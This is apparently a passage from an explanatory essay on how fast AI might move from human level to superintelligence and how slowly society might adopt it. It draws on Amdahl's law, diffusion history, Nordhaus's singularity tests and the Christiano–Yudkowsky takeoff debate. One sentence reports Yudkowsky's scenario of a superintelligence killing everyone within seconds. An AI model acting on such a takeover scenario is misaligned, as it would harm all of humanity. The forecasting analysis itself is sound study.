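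But uneven progress can also be fast. Vinge, writing in the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum* as Brooks, used an image from the economist Robin Hanson, in which a shoreline divides the tasks machines can do from those only people can do. The human tasks once formed a continent, but by the end of the 1900s they had shrunk to an archipelago. Machines could master the remaining tasks within a few years of one another, especially if many depend on the same few skills, such as learning from little experience. Machines that have only some abilities may also greatly speed up progress on the rest. For example, an AI that is excellent at AI research but very bad at laundry could help design a better robot.

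### What faster thinking leaves unchanged

Suppose a research project takes one year, and AI makes a share p of the work go s times faster. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The project now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so its total speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If 90% of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the project goes ten times faster, but if only half becomes instantaneous, it goes twice as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed it out for computers that divide a job among many processors.

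| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the top row, increasing the AI's speed from ten to a hundred times human speed makes the whole project less than 10% faster. In the bottom row, the same improvement makes the project more than five times as fast. So people who agree about how capable AI will be can still expect very different rates of progress if they disagree about how much of research it can take over.

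Physical experiments are the clearest example of the unchanged share. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), by a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, gives the example of drug development. Making a new molecule takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, and trials in patients take years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, and although cleverer physicists might have designed a better detector, people would still have had to build it.

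Computing power sets a similar limit in AI research. A researcher with a new idea for training a model has to train one to find out whether it works, and quicker thinking doesn't produce more chips. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, argued more broadly in *IEEE Spectrum* that exponential growth uses up resources exponentially, and he saw no reason for intelligent machines to be an exception. Collecting data from the world can be just as slow. An AI studying whether a teaching method still helps pupils five years later has to wait five years or guess.

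The formula limits how fast research can go, but the length of the passage also depends on how much research it needs. If people working at today's pace would take 300 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to 30. If they would take 30 years, the same speed-up would cut it to three. Nobody knows which figure is closer. An argument for decades therefore has to show both that the passage needs a lot of research and that some of that research can't be sped up.

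The formula also treats the slow share as fixed, but researchers have good reasons to shrink it. After AI has made 90% of the work ten times faster, the other tenth takes up more than half of the remaining time, so further effort saves the most time there. If researchers then halve that tenth, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 10 times to 20. They might replace some experiments with simulations, use cheaper tests that predict the result of an expensive one, or think longer before each experiment so that they need fewer.

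Jaffe and Sherburn's result is an example of such a workaround. A researcher who reaches the same score with half the computing gains as much as one whose experiments run twice as fast. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured work on a single chip, running one experiment at a time, and they warn that a bigger cluster can't substitute for more time. A thousand chips can run a thousand experiments at once, but a researcher needs time to learn from each result before choosing the next test.

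The share of research time spent waiting can probably shrink more in some fields than in others. Much of the waiting in software research comes from limited computing power, and researchers can get more out of that power by choosing better experiments. Some side effects of a drug appear only after ten years, and that wait is harder to avoid unless biologists learn enough to predict them.

### When each gain is harder than the last

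Research may also slow down because the easy discoveries come first. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves called this the "complexity brake" in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress, so understanding doesn't speed up the way computer chips do.

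Allen and Greaves argued against Kurzweil's date of 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they held that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to advance much faster. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from its complete anatomy alone, because one also has to know how the parts work together. Allen and Greaves allowed that rare insights could speed up progress, though nobody can predict when they will come.

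Kurzweil usually answers that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain itself. He argues that the genome contains the design and holds only about 30 to 100 million bytes once the repetition is removed. That limits the design's length, but a short design can still be hard to find, just as a short password can take a very long time to guess.

The history of AI since 2011 is a stronger reply. Engineers took the third route and built systems from scratch by training large networks on huge amounts of data. They still can't explain much of what happens inside those networks. The complexity of the brain held them back less than Allen and Greaves expected, because they mostly didn't need to understand the brain in detail.

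That reply covers the climb to human level, but the complexity brake could still slow progress beyond it. AI learned a great deal from text that people wrote, and there is no comparable body of text by superhuman authors. Suppose each doubling of ability takes four times as much research as the one before, while the improved AI works only twice as fast. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, even though AI does all the research. The complexity brake depends on difficulty growing faster than research effort, and whether it does is an empirical question.

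Hanson expects gradual progress for a different reason. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of separate mental tools, so there is "no one place to improve it". He expects superintelligence to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places, as industry did, though someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming and involved iron and coal might have imagined a blacksmith forging it. In nine years of AI research, he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

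Hanson generalised the point in 2018 in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, arguing that in most fields, studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, because it used none of what people knew about Go and still came to play better than programs that did. Hanson replied that one big jump, like one very large earthquake, shouldn't much change estimates of the usual size, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test. If AI advanced in unusually large jumps, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations, and he expected that they wouldn't.

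Hanson wrote his argument to oppose the idea that one project could leap far ahead of everyone else, and it is good evidence against that idea. It is much weaker evidence that the passage will take decades, since many small steps can follow one another quickly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 21 improvements that each made training about 14% faster on average together cut the training time by a factor of 15.

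Hanson himself does not expect a slow change, so a reader who uses his mechanism to argue for a thirty-year passage is departing from his forecast. He predicts rapid growth across the world once AI can replace most workers. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting the next economic transition to last "roughly" a decade, and as finding it plausible that another, to even faster growth, would follow within a year or two.

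### A model of discovery

Luuk has tried to calculate how much intelligence speeds up discovery. In his model, published in November 2026, an agent faces a pool of hypotheses, some of them productive and the rest dead ends. It picks one, spends a fixed time testing it and moves on. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others, as in a technology tree. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the pool is productive, the chance that the next pick is productive is

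π = β + (1 − β) × r.

Luuk calls an agent with β = 0.1 "regular" and one with β = 0.9 "superintelligent". When half of the hypotheses in the pool are productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 55% and 95%, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. When one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, the chances are 10.9% and 90.1%, and it is 8.3 times as fast. As r approaches zero, the advantage approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine times. Intelligence helps a great deal only when few hypotheses are productive, because otherwise even the regular agent succeeds often.

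Luuk then simulated six situations 100 times each. The table gives the average time the agent took to make every useful discovery within its reach, where one unit is the length of a quick digital test.

| Situation | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no added dead ends | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, three dead ends per real hypothesis | 98 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
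| Little knowledge, nine dead ends per real hypothesis, digital tests | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with compulsory approvals for ten key steps | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Little knowledge, nine dead ends per real hypothesis, physical tests 100 times slower | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with compulsory approvals for ten key steps | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The superintelligent agent has almost the same advantage with physical tests as with digital ones, but it takes about 93 times as long to finish with physical tests. Luuk's simulations therefore distinguish how much faster a machine is than a person from how long the machine takes, which people often confuse. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis would need 902 units with physical tests. The approvals have the effect that the speed-limit formula predicts. With digital tests, they add a similar amount of time for both agents,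 but that time makes up about four-fifths of the faster agent's total.

These times still have to be converted into days or years. With physical tests, the superintelligent agent needs the equivalent of about ten tests and the regular agent about 88. If a test takes a month, the superintelligent agent finishes in ten months and the regular one in a little over seven years. If a test takes three years, they finish in 29 and 263 years, respectively. So the model can produce a thirty-year passage only if one already assumes that the important tests take years and must mostly happen one after another.

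Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest assumption. A clever researcher might design one experiment that settles many questions, or build an instrument that makes all later tests faster. Luuk answers that someone has to test the new instrument too. That is true, but it only has to be tested once, and it saves time on every test afterwards. He also acknowledges that the model leaves out this kind of speed-up. The model also omits large numbers of agents running tests in parallel, which would help wherever one test doesn't depend on the result of another.

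The ceiling of nine has even less support, because it depends on choosing 0.1 for a regular agent. No measurement shows that human scientists pick the best hypothesis a tenth of the time. If they do so about once in a hundred picks, the ceiling rises to 100, and the advantage in Luuk's own simulation with physical tests rises to 55 times. The scale also stops at 1, so an agent that starts at 0.9 has almost nothing to gain from more intelligence. The model also leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence would come up with hypotheses that people would never put in the pool.

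Luuk says the main exception to his argument is digital work, where tests can run at computer speed. AI research falls largely within that exception. Training large models takes weeks or months, but researchers can try many ideas first on small models in hours. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress in medicine or materials than in AI's own abilities, and AI could become superintelligent well before it had cured many diseases.

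### From expert to unbeatable

Games are the usual evidence that machines pass people quickly, and Alexander's claim that the step from expert to genius is short rests partly on them. In chess, the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, and its successor Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, nine years later. In Go, AlphaGo beat a professional, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

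These figures depend heavily on the starting point. Chess programs began entering human tournaments in the late 1960s as weak amateurs and took about thirty years to reach the world championship. The change looks gradual over that whole period, but much quicker if measured from 1988. The later starting point is more relevant to the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, so the chess example favours a short passage.

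Games also lack most of the obstacles that would make the passage long. The rules are complete, a program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for real-world results, and every game ends with a clear result. Mathematics shares some of these advantages because a computer can check a formal proof, and AI went from matching the best Putnam entrants to proving the Riemann hypothesis in about a year. A safety researcher choosing between two projects has no such check. The quick passages in chess, Go and mathematics are good evidence for a quick passage in other work that machines can easily practise and score, but much weaker evidence for one in work where the only test is to carry out the plan and wait.

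## Why might society change slowly even if machines improve fast?

The dynamo, which generates electric current, dates from the 1870s. Electric motors worked by 1900, but they still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. If AI follows the same pattern, most workplaces could take decades to change even if machines surpass people at nearly every task within a few years.

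### Rebuilding the factory

A steam-powered factory ran on one big engine, which drove the machines through overhead shafts and belts, so every machine had to stand where a shaft could reach it. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how these factories adopted electricity. At first, owners often installed motors that each turned one section of shafting, an arrangement called group drive, and left the rest of the factory alone. The larger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Without the heavy shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

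To get the full benefit of unit drive, a firm needed a new factory, and owners whose old factories still worked had little reason to build one. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to this. Electricity also stayed expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities with large power stations brought the price down. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

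Electricity was only partly responsible for the gains. The United States had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had more reason to use each worker well, and good investment conditions helped them pay for new plants. The delay of nearly half a century therefore depended on prices, wages and politics as well as engineering, so it won't necessarily be the same for other technologies.

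IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. This is partly because a small sector adds little to national growth even when it improves quickly. A sector that makes up 2% of the economy and raises its productivity by 10% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points.

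Computers also seemed disappointing at first. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economist Brad DeLong recounts in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that productivity surged in the late 1990s, after firms had reshaped their administration around the new machines. The IMF article still counts computing as a fast case, because it brought quicker and larger gains than early steam did.

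Reorganising can even lower measured productivity at first, because a firm that pays its staff to redesign their work bears the cost now and gets the output later. Economists call this dip and later rise a J-curve. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, thinks the United States has reached the rising part. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that American productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, compared with 1.4% a year over the past decade. He added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. An article in *The Economist*, reprinted by The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, put growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. These estimates are so far apart that 2025 is poor evidence for either side.

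### A thirty-year passage in numbers

The share of firms that use a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. Few firms start early, because they have nobody to copy. Adoption is fastest around the halfway point, when there are many users to learn from and many firms still to convert, and it slows when only the reluctant are left. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the rate of growth is proportional to the share that has adopted multiplied by the share that hasn't. If the passage from 10% to 90% takes T years, the share after t years is

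s(t) = 1 / (1 + 9^(1 − 2t/T)).

For a passage of thirty years, the formula gives these values.

| Years since 10% | Share using the technology | Added over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 32% | 3.3 points |
| 15 | 50% | 3.7 points |
| 20 | 68% | 3.1 points |
| 30 | 90% | 1.2 points |

Even in the fastest year, the share rises by less than 4 percentage points. If "using" AI means having rebuilt the firm's work around it, about one firm in 27 makes the change that year. The change may shock everyone inside that firm, but nobody who follows the economy as a whole sees a sudden change. The climb from 1% to 10% takes another 16 years, so a "thirty-year" passage lasts about 63 years if one counts from 1% to 99%.

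A major technology can realistically take thirty years to spread. The share of electric power in American factories was roughly 50% in 1919 and 80% in 1929, and a logistic curve through those points takes about 32 years to go from 10% to 90%. Reorganising the factories took longer than this suggests, because a factory with group drive counted as electrified before anyone had changed its layout.

The largest yearly gain on such a curve is about 110/T percentage points. A ten-year passage therefore peaks at 11 points a year and a five-year passage at about 22, which would be easy to notice. But the curves look much alike near the start. One year after adoption reaches 1% of firms, it is at 1.2% on the thirty-year curve and 1.5% on the ten-year curve, so a slow start is weak evidence that the whole passage will be slow.

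### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean trivial. They expect AI to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades", and they present this as their median outcome without attaching probabilities to it.

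They divide progress into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion, in their narrower sense, is the wider adjustment of organisations and laws. For example, a lawyer might try a contract-drafting program within weeks of its release, but the law firm might need years to stop billing by the hour and to change whom it hires and how it trains them. A better language model speeds up invention but may do little to speed up diffusion.

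In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and they stress that they are not predicting a halt in those capabilities. Only evidence about how AI is used can test this view, so they did not see the widespread disappointment with GPT-5 as support for it. By the same reasoning, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against it.

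Society might change slowly because people can be slow to use new AI capabilities. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but much of that use was for routine work such as transcribing dictated notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

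Those figures are old by the standards of AI, and the first can be used to argue for either slow or fast change. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that GPT-5, which switches automatically to a thinking model for some requests, dramatically increased the use of such models. A product update removed that barrier, but others can last for decades. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

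They also give two reasons why a faster tool may not produce a faster result. Earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of many jobs, so the steps that remain slow are often the ones that regulation or other outside constraints hold back. In competitive fields, people may also use the gains to outdo one another. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write three times as many motions, the judge has more to read and the case may not end any sooner.

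Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a period of much faster progress. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still hold that the pace of social transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. In medicine, for example, enthusiasts say that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics have found the right obstacle but should also investigate whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

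This makes the length of the transition partly a matter of choice. If governments reform drug trials, professional licensing and the like, the transition gets shorter, so someone can accept the whole argument without expecting it to last thirty years. The philosopher Dan Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the best sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of change and do not dispute its direction.

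### Code, prescriptions and freeways

Software ought to be one of the quickest industries to change. Programmers took up AI early, they need no licence to use it, and they can deliver their products over the internet. Yet when the researchers Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured what happened, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the results in September 2026, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

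The formula for the limit on research speed shows how both figures can be true. A 180% rise makes coding activity 2.8 times as high as before. If writing code makes up about 36% of the work behind a release, doing that part 2.8 times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.3. On the same assumption, writing code instantly would speed up releases by a factor of less than 1.6, unless AI also took over testing, review and decisions about what to build. This is only a rough estimate, because 180% is the top of a range and a release may now contain more than it used to. The downloads suggest another limit, since people have only so much time to try new programs.

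Medicine is adopting AI in small, deliberate steps. A state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

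Utah bases supervision on the number of patients rather than years, so it could loosen within months if the service is popular. Expansion beyond the pilot will probably be slower. Acne creams are low-risk, so success with them is little evidence of how the service would do with heart drugs, and other states will make their own decisions. Still, Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, so one approval can cover many drugs.

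Regulators can also withdraw permission. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, but it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

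Both the safety record and the ban make sense, because a car can be safer than human drivers on average and still fail in ways they wouldn't, and regulators react to the failures they see. But the setback was partial, and the cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. An adoption curve for a whole economy smooths out thousands of advances and setbacks like these.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

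In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in national statistics, defining it as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. Faster computers don't guarantee such growth, because an economy also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace those inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

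Suppose the owners of capital receive 40% of national income and workers 60%, and better computers raise the effective amount of capital per worker a thousandfold. In the standard model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is then multiplied by

1000^((σ − 1)/σ),

where σ is the elasticity. If σ is 1.25, capital's share rises to 73%. If σ is exactly 1, it stays at 40%. If σ is 0.8, it falls to 11%, because human work has become the scarce ingredient and takes nearly all the spending. Growth can run away only in the first case, when machines can replace people easily enough that the economy no longer has to wait for them. Even then it takes time. In a simulation with σ at 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year, Nordhaus found that growth went off the chart after about 70 years.

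He then proposed six tests and applied them to American data that mostly ended around 2014. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated three of the tests and added other indicators. The table compares the results.

| Test | Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's verdict, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | elasticity above 1 | ambiguous, close to 1 | left out, hard to measure |
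| Productivity growth | speeding up | negative | neutral |
| Capital's share of income | rising towards 100% | weakly positive | strong evidence |
| Capital compared with output | rising ever faster | negative | left out, could move either way |
| Information technology's share of capital | rising towards 100% | weakly positive | mild to strong evidence |
| Growth that the statistics miss | rising | negative | left out, hard to measure |

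Two of Nordhaus's tests were positive, but the trends were slow. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. If the share kept rising at its rate since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. The trend in information technology's share of capital pointed to a date more than a century away. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

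The newer data don't overturn that result. Of the Stanford lab's 12 indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Growth in output, labour productivity and overall efficiency shows no break, and a transformation would have to change these measures. The harvest described by Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, does not yet show up clearly in its indicators.

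The two "strong" results are also weaker than they sound. The lab compares each indicator with the range it would expect if the earlier trend had gone flat in 2010, so an indicator that keeps climbing at its old pace can count as strong evidence. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets have both done this, and both were rising long before ChatGPT.

These tests can show whether a transformation has begun, but they are a poor guide to when one will begin. Nordhaus got his distant dates by extending slow trends in a straight line, whereas his own model predicts a long quiet period followed by a steep rise. Investment is a more forward-looking indicator. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarises an economic model that infers what growth the largest technology companies must expect to justify their spending, which the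 modellers put at $755 billion in 2026. The model implies that the companies expect average growth to rise from 2% to 7% a year. That would be extraordinary, though still far below Nordhaus's 20%. Companies have overbuilt before, so these expectations may be wrong.

### Can AI organise its own adoption?

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can help install itself. A firm that bought computers also needed technicians, security experts and special software, and might not have wanted to hire all those people. A sufficiently capable AI could do their work, starting the day after the firm signed a contract, and could also plan the human staff's training. Alexander also thinks AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer in nearly every way. By his account, computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs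 to being present in them, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage. His median of ten years for AGI to take over half of knowledge work reflects this comparison.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that people are adopting AI rapidly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they criticise a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, because it shows only how many curious people tried a website. In the 1990s, people had to wait for computers and internet access to become affordable, and learned to use them gradually as prices fell. A new AI feature now reaches everyone at once, on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it makes the change feel much faster than it is.

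Revenue is better evidence than the number of users, since firms seldom keep paying for something they don't use. But revenue doesn't show that firms have reorganised. A company can spend heavily on AI while every document still passes through the same five departments, much as factory owners bought electric motors but kept the overhead shafts.

The historical comparison is weakest where AI replaces people altogether. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. Steam and electricity multiplied what workers could do, but people still had to redesign the factories, and their time and skill limited how fast they could do it. That limit disappears if machines can do the redesigning too.

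Other limits remain, such as the owner of a working plant having the same reason to keep it however clever the engineers are. Competition may still force the owner to change, because a new company that builds its work around AI from the start has nothing to reorganise. Regulation is harder to get around. Alexander thinks that if AGI needs more than ten years to take over half of knowledge work, regulation will almost certainly be the reason. But he expects regulation to weaken as AI proves itself in jobs that need no approval, and he notes that regulators have delayed Waymo by only about five years.

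Nearly all the evidence so far comes from AI that people supervise. Software releases rose much less than coding activity, probably because people still had to review the code, test it and decide what to ship. An AI that could be trusted with those steps would remove much of that delay, so the 30% figure is a poor forecast if such an AI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they maintain that better design can't remove many of the obstacles because they lie outside the machines. On that reasoning, a thirty-year passage is most plausible in hospitals, courts and transport, where the law can require human approval, and least plausible in work that a new company can sell over the internet without anyone's permission.

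## Could a gradual passage still be over in a few years?

A gradual passage can still be fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each spot is only slightly higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away. In a continuous passage, machines go through every intermediate level of ability, but they may do so quickly. Alexander admits he used to call any continuous passage a "slow takeoff", a name that Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model he was reviewing, considers a mistake.

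Earlier arguments for gradual change assumed it would take a long time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate in which Robin Hanson compared the arrival of AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with one invention leading to another over decades or centuries. Ten years later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended a gradual takeoff that might last only a few years.

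### Four years, then one

In 2018, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would then mean output growing by about 19% a year over those four years, several times faster than the world economy grows now.

Suppose world output stands at 100 at the start of 2031, 200 at the end of 2034 and 400 at the end of 2035. This takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test and moderate on Bostrom's scale, even though the economy quadruples in five years. Christiano expected that going from AI that brings growth of 50% a year to AI that brings 100% would take years, not months or decades. He warned that people could easily fail to prepare in that time.

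Christiano argued that a weaker version of anything is easier to build than the full one, and that a somewhat weaker version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world first. He thought this reasoning had a very good record with earlier technologies, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

Economic history mostly supports his view. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but none since. Estimates of output that long ago are largely guesswork, but on this evidence even the Industrial Revolution was gradual. AI may not follow the same pattern, though, because unlike a steam engine, it might be able to design a better version of itself.

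Christiano's test measures economic growth, so it can be misleading about how suddenly AI's abilities improved. AI could improve steadily for ten years while regulation and old factories keep world growth at 3% a year. If a superintelligence then got past those obstacles and doubled output in one year, the takeoff would count as fast, even though AI's abilities never jumped. Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly expects an even more abrupt change, in which the economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligence kills everyone within seconds.

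### Chimpanzees and reactors

In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that a weaker version of a technology nearly always comes first but denied that that version has to matter. When a technology has a threshold, small steps can lead to a sudden result. About an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the *Flyer*, but these were not slightly slower aeroplanes.

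His best-known example is the human brain. Chimpanzees have, by his estimate, at least 95% of the human brain's design, but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection turned an ape ancestor into humans through fairly few genetic changes. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can make a mind far more general, and that AI developers may come across such a change too.

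Christiano had already answered this argument. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, so their failure at both is little evidence of how hard it would have been to make them slightly better at science. AI developers do select for usefulness, at every step. If an easy change could make AI far more useful, somebody would probably have tried it on a weaker system first. Yudkowsky replied that this is a reason AI could develop differently from the human brain, but not evidence that it will.

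In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the researcher Richard Ngo argues that chimpanzees have fairly good general thinking and social skills but seriously lack cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching. If he is right, humans pulled ahead largely because each generation could build on what the last one knew. Language models start by learning from an enormous store of human writing, so they may already have made that jump.

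Developments since 2021 fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Companies have earned tens of billions of dollars from systems that still fall short of people in many ways, and several companies have kept their systems close to the best available. Yudkowsky could still be right, because progress can look smooth right up to a threshold.

His other main argument is that AI can redesign itself, which apes never could. Christiano answered that weaker AI would do this too, only more slowly. Whether this feedback makes the passage last three years or thirty depends largely on how quickly research gets harder.

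### A simple model of research feedback

Suppose AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays the same. Capability here means the amount of research the AI can do in a month. It doubles, for instance, if research halves the computing power each AI needs, because the same chips can then run twice as many AIs. Let r be the number of times capability doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

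To double capability once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each further doubling of capability therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1, each doubling needs twice the work of the last but has twice the workforce to do it, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows how long ten doublings take for two starting speeds.

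| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 times | 1,023 years | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.77 | 1.23 times | 30 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |

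If the first doubling takes a year, raising r from 0.77 to 1.2 shortens the passage from thirty years to about six. That is a modest change in r, which nobody has measured well. The starting speed matters just as much. With an r of 0.77 and a first doubling of one month, progress slows throughout, but the passage still takes only two and a half years. That is shorter than the passage with an r of 2 and a first doubling of one year, where progress speeds up throughout.

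Ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024, but nobody knows whether reaching superintelligence takes ten. If five are enough and the first takes a year, the passage takes eight years at an r of 0.77 and just under three at an r of 2.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months while people did the research. They suggest, as a rough guess, that the first doubling after AI takes over could take only a month or two. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the first automated researcher could run millions of copies. But the early copies might be very inefficient. If each needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work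 of only a few thousand experts.

Forethought calls the outcome a "software intelligence explosion" if r is above 1 and a "fizzle" if r is below 1. A fizzle can still be dramatic. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so capability grows about thirtyfold in under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to a year of progress at the rate of early 2025, but starting from machines that can already do all AI research.

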